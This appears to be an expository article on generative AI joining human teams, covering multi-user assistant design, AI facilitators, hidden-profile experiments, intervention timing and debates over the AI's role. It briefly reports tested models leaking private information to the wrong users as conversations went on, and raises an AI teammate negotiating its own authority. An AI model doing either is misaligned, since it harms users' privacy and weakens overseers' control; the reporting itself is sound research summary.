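# Generative AI as a participant in human teams: effects on shared understanding, decisions and performance

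## What it means for an AI to take part in group work

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or speech on request. In its familiar form, one person types to a chatbot such as ChatGPT and nobody else sees the exchange. Most chatbots run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions. Companies and researchers now also put these models into groups, where the model receives a conversation among several people and its output appears in front of them. An AI system that contributes to a group's work in this way is an AI participant. Researchers want to know whether groups with an AI participant understand their problems better, make better decisions and produce better work, and how the people in them talk to each other.

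There is less evidence about AI in group work than the common phrase "human-AI team" suggests. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026), a review of 53 experiments, found that researchers mostly pair one person with one AI, often in games, object classification, or aviation, military and space tasks. These pairs have no second person who might know something different or disagree.

### From one user to several

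Chatbots are designed for one user in their input format and training as well as in the chat window. The software gives the model a transcript that labels each piece of text as one of three things: the developer's instructions, the user's message, or the model's own earlier reply. All users share one label, however many people are typing. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe the same assumption in training. The example conversations have a single user, and when developers later reward the model for answers that people prefer, they usually reduce those preferences to one score. When three colleagues share a chatbot, the software typically combines their messages under the single user label, with their names included as ordinary text. Teevan, in *From One to Many*, writing as Microsoft's chief scientist, calls today's models "fundamentally single-user".

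A model working with several users, unlike one serving a single user, has to keep track of who said what, whose request takes priority when two conflict, and which facts it may share with whom. Yang and colleagues built scenarios around these problems. In one, a chief executive tells the assistant to halt work on a new product while an engineer asks it to carry on and post updates to a personal blog. In another, an engineer asks for salary figures that a human resources director may see but the engineer may not. They tested 26 models, and in some scenarios another model played the users. The models often failed to keep their priorities stable when users' wishes conflicted, and they leaked more private information as conversations went on. The scenarios had explicit rules about who outranks whom, which real teams often lack.

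An assistant can also involve people who don't use it. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of such cases in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*. For instance, an assistant may treat a colleague's words as the user's own input if the colleague talks within range of the microphone. The review included only studies that described some risk, so it shows what can go wrong but gives little evidence of how often.

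### Four arrangements

The least intrusive way to bring AI into a group is to give each member a chatbot that only they can see. Virginia Tech's *The Effect of Use of Generative AI on Group Problem Solving* describes an experiment in which two people solve a murder mystery together. In one version, each of them consults a chatbot separately. Only the two people take part in the shared conversation, but either may pass on something a chatbot wrote, and the other can't easily tell.

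Alternatively, the group can put one ordinary chatbot on a screen that everybody watches. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a 2024 field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, did this with pairs of employees, one from research and development and one from the commercial side. The pairs met over Microsoft Teams, and one member shared a screen and submitted the pair's proposal. Half of the team arms had access to a tool built on GPT-4. The chatbot is the same as in solitary use and still waits for a prompt, but the people have to agree on what to ask and how to interpret the reply. In *When Teams Embrace AI* (2025), pairs on a creative design task asked each other for suggestions while writing prompts, and one pair used ChatGPT's drafts to show each other what they meant until they agreed. Xu, Kharrufa and colleagues (2026), in *AI as an Agent and Collaborative Space*, saw something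 similar among 27 students. When the students used the AI together in a live session, its output became something the group could point at and argue over. When they used it separately and brought the results along later, they negotiated less. That study relied on observation and interviews, so it doesn't show how large the difference was.

A facilitator, human or AI, steers how a group discusses without supplying the answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) placed an AI facilitator in the text chat of three-person groups choosing a job candidate. It summarised the discussion, prompted members who had gone quiet, and played devil's advocate when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast. The model had access only to what members typed, not to the candidates' ratings. But a devil's advocate message puts forward an alternative option, which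 brings the facilitator close to taking part in the argument.

A peer agent takes part in group work by offering ideas, facts and opinions on the task itself, as a colleague would. In *Exploring The Impact Of Proactive Generative AI Agent Roles*, Mukhopadhyay, Salubre and colleagues (2026) gave groups of four people a digital escape room, a set of linked puzzles with a time limit, and added a peer agent, Ava, that proposed ideas and answered questions. The same groups also worked with a facilitator agent, Fiona, which offered summaries and ways of organising the work. Both agents were proactive, meaning that they acted without being asked. The two roles come from an older classification whose third role is the expert, which has specialist skill but mostly waits for a question. A chatbot on a shared screen is closer to the expert role.

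None of these arrangements is tied to a particular model, and they can overlap. In one version run by Córdova and colleagues, the facilitator messaged each member privately. Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, put the same voice agent into two-person video calls in three ways: at the table and free to speak at any time, off to the side until someone invited it in, or in a separate room that each person visited alone. Two studies of "GPT-4 in teams" may therefore involve quite different arrangements. When reading any such study, it helps to ask who sees the AI's messages, whether they concern the task or the discussion, and whether anyone has to ask for them. The same questions apply to products such as Claude Tag, which put shared assistants into team workspaces.

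### Sensemaking

Before a group can decide anything, it usually has to work out what is going on. The organisational psychologist Karl Weick established this process, called sensemaking, as a subject of study. *Organizing and the Process of Sensemaking* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 2005) describes it as turning circumstances into a situation that people can understand in words and use as a basis for action. For example, when a software company notices that customers are cancelling, someone might blame the price rise and the others might agree that the timing fits. The company can then act on that explanation, whether or not it is correct.

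Weick's *Sensemaking in Organizations* lists seven properties of sensemaking. It is social, so the account takes shape between people. It is retrospective, in that people act and then look back to find meaning in what they did. It is driven more by plausibility than by accuracy, since a team that waits for the true story may never act. The other four properties concern people's sense of who they are, their part in creating the situations they face, the continuous flow of events, and the small cues from which they build a larger picture. The danger is that people notice what their existing categories have prepared them to notice. The Academy of Management's *Karl Weick Embracing Curiosity in the Face of Uncertainty* recalls Weick's phrase for this, "believing is seeing."

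In computer science, Russell, Stefik and colleagues (1993), in *The Cost Structure of Sensemaking*, used the same word for the search for a good representation of a body of data, such as a table or a set of categories, that lets someone answer a particular question. Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card, writing in 2005 about intelligence analysts, turned this into a sequence of steps. Their model has two loops, one for gathering and filtering material and one for fitting an explanation to it, and analysts keep moving between them. Guan and Rieh (2026), in *Envisioning Sensemaking in Multi-Human, Multi-Agent Collaborative Knowledge Work*, illustrate the steps with an imaginary financial analyst. She collects raw data on prices, trading volume and news, and sorts it into "shoeboxes" by year. She notices that shares in a sector tend to fall when the gap between risky and safe interest rates widens,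 and pulls out the episodes that fit as evidence. From those she forms the hypothesis that betting against the sector is profitable once the gap passes a certain size. An AI assistant then points out that she has ignored episodes in which the gap widened and shares did not fall, so she goes back and narrows the hypothesis.

In Pirolli and Card's account, an analyst checks her explanation against the evidence, and she could do so alone. In Weick's, people reach an explanation by talking, and it is good enough when it lets them carry on. An LLM can take over steps in both processes, by sorting the collected material or by offering the group an explanation. Guan and Rieh worry that a ready-made synthesis leaves people with nothing to do except judge whether it sounds plausible. If Weick is right that people judge explanations by their plausibility anyway, they will easily accept fluent text.

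### Missing facts and disputed meanings

A group can fail to understand its situation because it lacks facts or because its members disagree about what the facts mean. In *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design* (1986), Daft and Lengel called the first problem uncertainty and the second equivocality, which is more commonly called ambiguity. According to TheorizeIt's *Media richness theory*, a group facing uncertainty knows its question but lacks the information to answer it, whereas a group facing equivocality does not know what to ask.

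In the software company example, not knowing how many of the departing customers were on the old price plan is uncertainty, and someone can look up the answer. But even if everyone has the full list, the sales staff might see a pricing problem, the engineers might see the effect of two bad outages, and the finance director might be pleased because the customers who left were costing money. More data won't settle this, since they disagree about which numbers matter and what the company is trying to do. Daft and Lengel thought managers suffered more from a lack of clarity than from a lack of data.

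Most experiments on AI in groups test only uncertainty. Researchers who want to measure accuracy need a task with an agreed right answer, and most of the ambiguity has already been removed from such a task. Córdova and colleagues told their participants that the correct candidate was the one with the most ratings of "exceptional". A real hiring committee would argue about whether to choose that way at all. So when an AI helps a group decide correctly in such an experiment, the result carries over to cases where a group lacks facts or fails to share them, but not necessarily to disputes about meaning.

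### The hidden profile

The standard laboratory task for studying how groups fail to share facts is the hidden profile, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, describe it as a choice among several options where no member can identify the best one without exchanging information with the others. Some facts are given to every member and others to only one, and the shared facts point to a different option than the unshared facts.

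Suppose three people must choose between options A and B, and the better option is simply the one with more merits.

| Who | Merits of A they know | Merits of B they know | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 | A, by 3 to 2 |
| Ben | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 4 | A, by 3 to 2 |
| Chloe | 1, 2, 3 | 5, 6 | A, by 3 to 2 |
| All three together | 3 merits | 6 merits | B, by 6 to 3 |

If the group votes without discussion, it chooses A unanimously and everyone is satisfied. The members find B only if their discussion brings out enough of what each of them alone knows.

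Even a conversation without prejudice can fail here. If each of three people has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact she knows, regardless of who else knows it, a merit of A that all three know comes up with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. A merit of B that only one person knows comes up 30 percent of the time. On average the group hears 2.0 merits of A (3 × 0.66) and 1.8 merits of B (6 × 0.30), so A still looks better. Under these assumptions, B pulls ahead only when people mention more than about 38 percent of what they know. Probability alone can therefore explain some of the shared information bias, the tendency of groups to discuss what everyone already knows more than what only one member knows.

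Zercher and colleagues draw on a model by Felix Brodbeck and others, which adds two psychological causes that make the problem worse, beyond the shared information bias. The first is a negotiation focus, in which members trade the preferences they arrived with instead of discussing the facts. This leads to the wrong choice when all three arrived preferring A. The second is social validation. People give more credit to information that someone else can confirm, and neither Ben nor Chloe can confirm merit 1 of option B when Ann mentions it. Córdova and colleagues give an overlapping list that is closer to what an outsider watching the chat would notice: there is too much to keep track of, some members hardly speak, and the group settles on an early favourite.

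In their own study, each of the three candidates had ten attributes. Everyone could see four of them, and each of the other six was known to only one member. Of the 46 groups that worked without AI, 15 unanimously chose the right person. On average, these groups brought up 1.7 of the best candidate's six privately held attributes, or 28 percent. The task differs from the one in the table, so this figure should not be used directly in the calculation above, but it gives an idea of how little of what people know comes out in a short chat. Other hidden profile studies with AI in the group include one by Zercher and colleagues, with 81 teams, and Alsobay's *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), with 281.

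### What a team experiment can compare

Whatever the task, "the team with AI did well" means nothing until one knows what it did better than. There are four candidates. With invented scores, for a team that gets 72 points with an AI participant:

| Comparison | Invented score | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 50 | The whole package, people plus AI, beats one unaided person. It cannot show which part helped. |
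| The team without AI | 60 | The AI improved this team by 12 points. |
| One person with AI | 70 | The other members added 2 points, for a lot more working hours. |
| The AI alone | 75 | The people cost the AI 3 points. |

All four lines describe the same team. An experimenter who tested only the team without AI would report a success, and one who tested only the AI would recommend giving the task to the AI.

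Few experiments include all four conditions. *The Cybernetic Teammate* randomly assigned 791 professionals to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI, but it didn't test the AI alone, so it can't show whether GPT-4 would have matched the people if given the same briefs. Córdova and colleagues compared their AI-facilitated groups only with groups that had no facilitator. They defend this choice by saying that most real discussions have no facilitator and that they wanted to know whether the AI helps in those settings. That seems fair, but the result doesn't show how the AI compares with a human facilitator or with a model that decides alone.

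The AI-alone comparison matters because of complementarity, the hope that people and AI together do better than the better of the two alone. As a formula, the gain is

*performance together − max(performance of the people alone, performance of the AI alone)*

and complementarity exists when the result is above zero. Beating the unaided people is a much lower bar. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, measured both bars across 420 published papers, using AI agents to search the literature and extract the numbers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone, and in those the combination fell 0.35 standard deviations short of the better of the two. The results varied a great deal from study to study. The experiments that bothered to test the AI alone may also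 differ from the rest, as Vaccaro and colleagues themselves warn. They found smaller losses, or gains, where people and AI divided the work between them, though that is a correlation across studies and nobody randomised it.

Complementarity sometimes occurs even though the average is below zero. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. Copying the model's answers could not explain all of people's improvement over working alone, because they improved even on questions the model could not solve by itself. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AIs that were all right 66 percent of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The better the separation, the more often a person and an AI together beat both the person alone and the AI alone. People seem to need some signal of when to overrule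 the AI. Both experiments paired one person with one AI, however, and in a group, someone who wants to overrule the AI also has to persuade the others.

To compare a team with an AI working alone, researchers have to decide how much the AI knows. A current model that is given all the facts in a hidden profile only has to count the facts that favor each option. If it gets only the facts that everyone shares, it will pick the wrong option as confidently as people do. Zercher and colleagues tested both conditions, giving the AI all the information in some teams and only part of it in others. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues designed puzzles that the best models of the time could not solve from the puzzle alone. This kept the AI from simply winning, but it also tied the result to the models of that time. The comparison is even harder with ambiguous problems, which have no answer key for scoring the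 team, the person or the AI.

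## How an AI decides when and to whom to speak in a group

A chatbot with one user doesn't have to decide when or to whom to speak, because it replies to that user after each message. In a group, people write most of their messages to each other. An AI that answered every message would take over the conversation, but if it answered only direct questions, it would say nothing when nobody thought to ask.

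*Multi-User Chat Assistant (MUCA)* (Mao, Ting and colleagues, 2024), which describes a Microsoft system for group chats, splits the problem into what to say, when to say it, including whether to stay silent, and whom to say it to, which can be one person, several or everybody. According to *Beyond What to Say* (2026), timing is awkward even in typed chat. Each message is complete when it appears, so the AI has no end of a turn to listen for and must keep deciding whether to contribute. Bad timing is more disruptive in speech. *Jarvis* (2026), which describes a voice agent for groups, notes that people can skim or ignore a chat message while they carry on talking, but a spoken remark interrupts everyone. The agent therefore looks for evidence that the group is missing a checkable fact or has got one wrong, and has not already corrected itself.

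### Speaking on a schedule

The simplest way to time an AI's contributions is to prompt it at fixed intervals. In Alsobay's experiment, groups of five had ten minutes to choose a host city for a sporting event, and the software sent the conversation to GPT-4o every 90 seconds, six times in all. The model received a timestamped transcript, the names of the people present, and the minutes elapsed and remaining. Its instructions were to make sure that everyone was heard and to keep track of the pros and cons. The software skipped a turn if nobody had written anything or if the last message was the model's own. Anyone could also type "@Facilitator" to get an answer outside the schedule.

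The model could choose what to say and whom to address, but its instructions required it to send a message every time. Its messages averaged 79 words, against 9 for the human facilitators in other groups, and 68 percent of them addressed a member by name, against 25 percent for the human facilitators. Participants found the AI more distracting than the human facilitators, although they rated neither as very distracting. Some felt rushed, and one wrote that it "singled me out". The 70 groups with an AI facilitator called on it directly only 114 times, fewer than two requests per group, so an AI that waited for questions might have spoken very little. However, the groups might have asked more if it hadn't already been speaking every 90 seconds.

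### Speaking when a score is high enough

Córdova and colleagues used the state of the conversation, instead of a timer, to decide when the AI should speak. Every 10 seconds, their software checks for new messages from the three participants. If there are any, it sends the transcript to an evaluator, GPT-5, which scores from 0 to 100 how much each of three messages would help at that moment: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, or a devil's advocate message.

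The evaluator scores each type of message using a written guide, in which 80 to 100 means a strong need, 60 to 70 a moderate need, 40 to 50 neutral, and 10 to 30 that the message would do harm. Under the guide, the summary score should rise when several topics are running in parallel or somebody asks what the group has covered. The nudge score should rise when a member hasn't written anything in the last eight to ten lines, and the devil's advocate score when everyone agrees quickly without objections. All three scores should be low when the discussion has only just started, or when the facilitator has recently posted a message of the same kind.

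Only the highest score counts, and the facilitator speaks only if that score is above 70. "Moderate need" stops at 70, so the evaluator has to find something close to a strong need. The software then calls GPT-5 again, as a generator, to write that one message in fewer than 75 words. If anyone has written in the meantime, the software discards the draft instead of posting it and starts again from the new transcript.

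Suppose Ann, Ben and Chloe are using this system to choose among candidates A, B and C. The conversation and scores are invented, but they follow the guide.

| Time | What has happened in the chat | Summary | Nudge | Devil's advocate | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:30 | Greetings; Ann asks whom the others prefer | 10 | 15 | 10 | Nothing |
| 2:00 | Ann and Ben have exchanged six ratings; Chloe has written only "ok" | 65 | 85 | 20 | Starts writing a nudge to Chloe |
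| 2:10 | Chloe writes that B is exceptional at teaching | 75 | 25 | 20 | Discards the nudge, scores again, posts a summary |
| 3:20 | Ben proposes B; Ann and Chloe agree | 30 | 20 | 90 | Posts a case for A |
| 3:40 | Ann adds that A is exceptional at mentorship, which she had not mentioned | 45 | 20 | 25 | Nothing |
| 5:00 | Nobody has written for over a minute | none | none | none | Nothing |

Without the final check, the facilitator would have told Chloe to speak up just after she had spoken. But the median gap between messages in the experiment was 14 seconds, and if a system takes longer than that to score and write, the check will keep discarding its drafts until people slow down. The last row shows that a group that stops altogether gets no help, because the evaluator runs only after somebody writes, even though the guide lists long pauses as a reason to nudge.

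Besides the transcript, the generator had a list of which participant held the ratings for which criteria, but not the ratings themselves. The list showed, for example, that the first participant had the ratings for mentorship and teaching. Such a list helps a good deal in deciding whom to ask about what, and a facilitator in an ordinary meeting would rarely have one.

The same loop controlled both the shared facilitator and the version that messaged each member privately. Groups chose correctly equally often with either, but participants rated the shared facilitator higher on seven of eight questions, and one member with a private facilitator disliked that it "had different responses for every group member". However, Córdova and colleagues cite earlier research in which private nudges worked better than public ones. This may be because a public nudge can embarrass the person who receives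 it, as it did some of Alsobay's participants. A summary doesn't embarrass anyone in this way, so perhaps whether to message the whole group or one member depends on the kind of message.

Groups made better decisions with this facilitator, while Alsobay's groups did not improve. It is unclear whether timing explains this difference, because the two experiments also used different models, group sizes, tasks and instructions, and neither varied timing alone.

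### Too early, or not at all

In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can pick a good moment to speak. They had 89 people chat in groups of two to four about a research topic or about plans for a trip or event. Afterwards, the participants wrote 384 factual messages that would have helped their discussions. For each message, the group's members marked the best point to insert it and the range of points they would have accepted. The researchers then gave 15 models one message at a time, replayed the conversation turn by turn, and asked at each turn whether to post the message now, with no way to take back a yes.

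In the live version of the task, the models chose a turn that at least one participant had marked as ideal 19.0 percent of the time, averaged over all models and settings. When they could see the finished conversation first, they did so 57.8 percent of the time. In the live version, 46.4 percent of their messages came earlier than any participant would have accepted, and only 1.0 percent came too late for everyone. The live task was also hard for people who had not been in the conversations, who chose an ideal turn 23.7 percent of the time and were too early 39.7 percent of the time. The best model setting, Gemini 3.6 Flash with reasoning, chose an ideal turn more often than they did, at 32.8 percent.

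The models post too early partly because they decide again at every turn whether to speak. Suppose the right moment for a message is the 26th turn, and at each earlier turn the model has a 3 percent chance of wrongly deciding to post. The chance that it gets through all 25 turns without a mistake is 0.97²⁵, or about 47 percent, so it posts too early more than half the time. The models' written reasoning suggests another cause. When they decided to post, they argued in 92.8 percent of their justifications that the message was relevant to the current turn, and considered whether a later turn might be better in only 0.14 percent.

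The models fell short of a standard that the participants themselves only partly agreed on. Everyone in the group picked the same ideal turn for only 30 percent of messages, though for 77 percent there was at least one turn that everyone would have accepted. The participants also chose with hindsight, and the conversation might have gone differently if the message had really appeared.

Other studies have found that AI models often stay silent when they should speak. *When2Speak* (2026) tested four models that had received further training on group conversations. They spoke on only 21 to 26 percent of the turns where they should have, and wrongly broke in less than 1 percent of the time. *Speak for Me* (2026) found that AI delegates, which attend meetings in somebody's place, also failed mainly by staying silent. Giving a delegate more of the raw transcript did not solve this, but having it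 maintain an explicit record of the state of the meeting helped.

These findings may be compatible. In the test by Wang and colleagues, the model already has a useful message and only has to choose when to send it, whereas a meeting delegate first has to recognize that there is something to contribute. A model could send prepared messages too soon and still miss most of the openings where it has to come up with the message itself. If so, raising or lowering a threshold like Córdova's will reduce one error but increase the other, and better timing will have to come from interpreting the conversation better.

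### Rules, private thoughts and edits

The system that Mao and colleagues built has three parts. The first breaks the group's task into sub-topics before the chat starts. For a book exchange, these might include the venue and how to collect donations. During the chat, the second part tracks whether each sub-topic is undiscussed, under discussion or well covered. It also keeps a running summary of each person's views and counts how often and how much each person writes. The third part chooses among seven strategies, including staying silent.

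The system ranks its strategies and uses the highest-ranked one whose condition is met. Answering a direct question to the AI always ranks first. The default order after that is summarizing (once enough people have been active since the last summary), encouraging quiet members, moving to a new sub-topic, helping with a disagreement, and making an unprompted remark. The rule for identifying quiet members is deliberately cautious. A person must have written much less than average over a long stretch of the conversation and very little in the most recent stretch, which is a tenth as long.

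By default, a summary that barely meets its condition takes precedence over a badly needed nudge, whereas Córdova's evaluator would compare the two. The advantage of the ranked list is that a designer can see why the AI spoke. When a model returns a score of 85, the only explanation is the justification it wrote itself.

Both of these systems choose a type of message and then write it. The Inner Thoughts framework, as *Beyond What to Say* describes it, reverses this order. A model continuously writes private thoughts alongside the conversation, rates how much reason there is to express each one, and uses the ratings to decide whether to speak. It can therefore judge a specific contribution rather than the general idea that a summary might help, but it also generates a lot of text that nobody reads.

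An agent with access to the group's work can change the work instead of speaking. Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, built a platform for this purpose, called Pairit, and used it to study people writing advertisements. Every 10 seconds, the software prompted GPT-4o to decide whether to act or wait, so the agent, unlike Córdova's facilitator, could act during a silence. It received the task description, the chat, the current text, earlier submissions, the time elapsed, a record of its own actions and reasoning, and a new screenshot whenever the image changed. It could send messages, edit any part of the text, and choose or generate a picture. It could do everything its human partner could except submit the finished advertisement.

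Even with all this context, Ju and Aral needed trial and error to get the model to behave sensibly. They added questions to the prompt that made it reflect on the state of the collaboration, because without them it did things like sending the same message repeatedly. The pairs of one person and one agent made 50 percent more advertisements per worker than pairs of people, but an agent in a pair doesn't have to decide whom to address. In a larger group, an edit isn't addressed to anyone in particular, and it changes the draft for everyone, including the people who didn't notice it.

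### What the AI knows about the group

An AI participant needs at least the transcript, and Alsobay's facilitator had little other information. Pairit's agent also saw the team's work. Memory can add what happened earlier. Mao and colleagues kept running summaries partly because the models of early 2024 were slow and expensive to run on long transcripts. That reason is weaker now, but an AI that remembers previous meetings could still tell current members what the team tried before most of them joined.

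A problem arises when the AI has information that only one member gave it. Suppose Chloe has told her private assistant that she once worked with candidate B and found him unreliable. If the same assistant then joins the group chat, it has the kind of fact that hidden profile groups fail to share, but Chloe has not chosen to share it. The assistant could let the remark influence its advice without explaining why, which would steer Ann and Ben on grounds they cannot examine. It could ignore the remark, and the group might hire B. Or it could privately suggest that Chloe bring it up. The last option seems best, and the private version of Córdova's facilitator comes close to it. Each member's facilitator knew which criteria only that member held and could encourage the member to discuss them.

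OpenAI chose to keep private and group conversations separate in ChatGPT. When group chats launched, Ubergizmo (2025) reported that the model neither uses nor shares an individual's stored memories in a group. If somebody starts a group from an existing private chat, the system makes a copy and leaves the original private. This separation keeps the model from mentioning private facts that Chloe might have been glad to share. But it doesn't depend on the model's discretion, which matters because the models that Yang and colleagues tested leaked more as conversations went on.

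### What teams asked for

Johnson, Peralta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Collaborative GenAI Agents in Synchronous Group Settings*, asked 25 professionals in six existing teams what they would want from an AI in their meetings. The teams included a group of software developers, the board of a science education charity and several university offices. To prompt their ideas, the researchers gave them mixed reality headsets that showed AI agents as human figures around the table. The agents joined a discussion about whether the city should install street lights with cameras and sensors. A language model wrote what the agents said, but in the group discussion a researcher decided when each one spoke or raised its hand, so the participants were judging agents whose timing was set by a person.

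They wanted an agent to know when to interrupt and to pick up on the tone of the room. They also wanted to be able to switch it off, or to have it signal that it had something to say and wait to be invited in. A signal like a raised hand helps with timing because an agent that signals too early draws a glance instead of interrupting the group. People would still have to notice the signal and decide what to do about it.

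Most participants did not want the agent to have the same standing as the people. Some suggested placing it away from the table, and one wanted to tell it to take the team only halfway to an answer. They feared that employers would use it to watch them. "Create tools for monitoring tracking, and oversight, and we will hate it," one wrote. They saw merit both in having the agent talk to everyone and in having it talk to one person. If everybody hears a claim, a single sceptic is enough to make the group question it. A person who hears it first can filter it so that it doesn't sway the whole group at once.

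The participants had volunteered to try a new technology, and they were imagining a future AI colleague after ten minutes with a mock-up. Their answers are a good guide to what would make a team switch an agent off in its first week, but a weaker guide to what would help the agent work.

### Products

In ChatGPT's group chats, which OpenAI launched in November 2025, the model follows the conversation and decides when to contribute. According to UC Today's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Group Chats, Bringing AI Into Your Conversations*, each person sets up a short profile with a name and photo, which makes it easier to tell who is speaking. *GroupGPT* (2026) lists similar efforts by the Chinese companies ByteDance, which has explored agents for TikTok chat groups, and Tencent, which has put group assistants into its Yuanbao app.

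ChatGPT's group chats require everyone to use ChatGPT. Other products, such as Anthropic's Claude Tag for workplaces, can be added where the group already talks. Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025) describes a bot from Continua that users add to an existing group by its phone number or, on Discord, by its user name. This is easier for the group, but it also lets one member share everyone's messages with an AI.

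## Three views of the role AI should have in a team

A designer can decide what an AI sees and when it speaks without deciding its role in the team. People who build and study these systems disagree about what that role should be, and most of them lean towards one of three views. On the teammate view, the AI should be a peer that offers ideas and argues for them. On the facilitator view, it should run the discussion and leave the judgement to people. On the tool view, it should remain something that people operate, like a chatbot that waits for a prompt, however capable it becomes. The same person might want a tool in an operating theatre and a teammate in a brainstorming session.

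An old equation makes it easier to see what each view promises. In *Why Teams Don't Work*, the psychologist Richard Hackman recalls Ivan Steiner writing it on the board in a course on groups:

*actual productivity = potential productivity − process losses*

Potential productivity is what the team could achieve with everything its members bring. Process losses are what it wastes through poor coordination and weak motivation. Hackman was surprised that the equation had no term for gains from working together, but he reports that teams usually do worse than the sum of their members' contributions.

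Suppose a team has a potential of 100 points and loses 30, so it achieves 70. A facilitator tries to reduce the losses and could at best bring the team to 100. A peer agent brings new knowledge and might raise the potential to 130, but it is one more participant to listen to, so the losses might grow to 45 and the team would achieve 85. A tool that makes each person more capable might raise the potential to 115 and leave the losses at 30, which also gives 85. These numbers are invented, and part of the disagreement is about what the real ones are. The rest is about who answers for the result, which the equation leaves out.

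### The AI as a team member

The teammate view is older than ChatGPT. In 2018, 65 researchers who study collaboration submitted 819 research questions about a future in which machines join teams. Seeber, Bittner and colleagues turned these into a research agenda in *Machines as teammates* (2020). They define a machine teammate as one that draws inferences, finds information that tests the team's assumptions, argues about proposals with evidence, suggests solutions to open-ended problems, and takes part in deciding.

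To get the researchers thinking, the survey described a hurricane hitting Florida. Jim, a technician, wants to send a repair robot to a highway bridge with cracking columns. Kate, an AI weather expert, objects that a clinic with 30 critical patients has lost power and that the storm surge will reach it in 20 minutes. Jim asks his boss, Mike, who remembers another robot that was due for maintenance. It might have enough material left to patch the worst cracks, so they may be able to help both the clinic and the bridge.

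In this story, Kate objects without being asked and gives a reason, which prompts Jim and Mike to look for a better plan. A system that only answered Jim's questions would have helped him get the robot to the bridge. But Mike finds the better plan and makes the final decision, so being a member of this team means being entitled to object without having a vote.

Seeber and colleagues thought such a teammate would have to be much more capable than the chatbots of their day. Current language models can do most of what their definition lists, at least in text, so the debate has shifted from whether such a teammate can be built to whether a team should want one.

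In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues offer a reason to want AI as a teammate. They argue that organisations use teams because teams handle complex problems better than individuals do, because they combine expertise that no one person has, and because people find working with others motivating. A language model that can provide part of each benefit does part of a teammate's job.

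The argument about performance is that colleagues give each other feedback on unfinished work and catch each other's blind spots, and a model can also respond to a half-finished idea. Much of professionals' expertise is tacit, meaning that they picked it up by working alongside others and would struggle to write it down. Earlier software mostly automated tasks that could be spelled out in explicit steps, but Dell'Acqua and colleagues think generative AI can engage with tacit knowledge because it can hold an open-ended conversation in ordinary language. A chemist could ask it how a supermarket buyer would react to a new detergent. Previously, she would have needed to ask a commercial colleague.

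Dell'Acqua and colleagues' experiment at Procter & Gamble found gains on all three grounds for people who had AI, including the social one, where a machine seems least likely to help. They accept that AI can't reproduce the full richness of human contact, but point out that conversational AI has reduced distress in earlier studies and that people's feelings about a technology affect whether they keep using it.

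Doing part of a teammate's job is not the same as being a teammate. *There is No 'AI' in 'TEAM'! Or is there?* tries to close this gap by looking at what makes teamwork effective. The paper grants that AI has no consciousness or human-like intentions. But it holds that effective teamwork rests on complementary contributions as well as mutual understanding, so something that contributes to the shared result and influences decisions has a claim to membership even if it understands nothing in the human sense. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, write that machines are good at fast computation and finding patterns in large amounts of data, while people are good at context, ethical judgement and reasoning under uncertainty. They also insist that people keep the final decision in fields such as healthcare and aviation, so in their version, as in the hurricane story,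 AI can be a member of the team without being an equal one.

A team that treats an AI as a full member has to supervise it differently. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) applies this idea to industrial plants, where operators and technicians are used to mastering their equipment. With an AI teammate, oversight would become critical discussion with the AI. The staff would regularly review its performance and negotiate what it may do next, such as whether it may set the date of a repair and choose the crew. The teammate view starts to look uncomfortable here, because a full member would also take part in that negotiation, and the AI would be arguing about how much authority it should have.

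Seeber and colleagues advocate machine teammates, but they also list 17 effects that could turn out well or badly. One risk comes with the success they hope for, because if a machine's contributions are consistently useful and improve the team's decisions, people may come to depend on it and lose the ability to criticise it. People can also trust a machine too little. The paper describes expert polygraph examiners who disregarded advice from an AI that detects deception, even when it was correct, because it threatened their confidence in their own skill.

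### The AI as facilitator

Supporters of the facilitator view rely on a distinction that meeting researchers drew long before language models. In *Meeting Facilitation*, Miranda and Bostrom (1999) compared facilitators' process interventions with their content interventions. As Alsobay explains the terms, a process intervention structures the discussion, for example by setting an agenda, keeping time, bringing in people who have not spoken, or helping the group put together what it has heard. A content intervention adds new information or the facilitator's own judgement, interpretation or recommendation.

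In the hiring group of Ann, Ben and Chloe, asking "Chloe, what did your part of the file say about B?" is a process intervention, while saying "B looks stronger than A" is a content intervention. The question can be useful even if the facilitator has no idea who the best candidate is, but the opinion is only as good as the facilitator's judgement.

The argument for restricting an AI to supporting a group's process starts from the claim that groups often fail even when they have the knowledge and intelligence they need. Córdova and colleagues give the example of the September 11 attacks. Different American agencies held different clues to the plot, and the commission that investigated blamed the failure to connect them on resistance to sharing information. Alsobay lists causes that operate in much smaller groups. People put in less effort when they work in a group (social loafing), and some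 are anxious about speaking up, particularly to disagree. People also tend to bring up facts that favour the option they already like. Adding a clever member doesn't obviously fix these problems, and it might encourage more loafing. Better process would help, and Córdova and colleagues designed their facilitator to supply it through summaries, nudges and devil's advocate messages.

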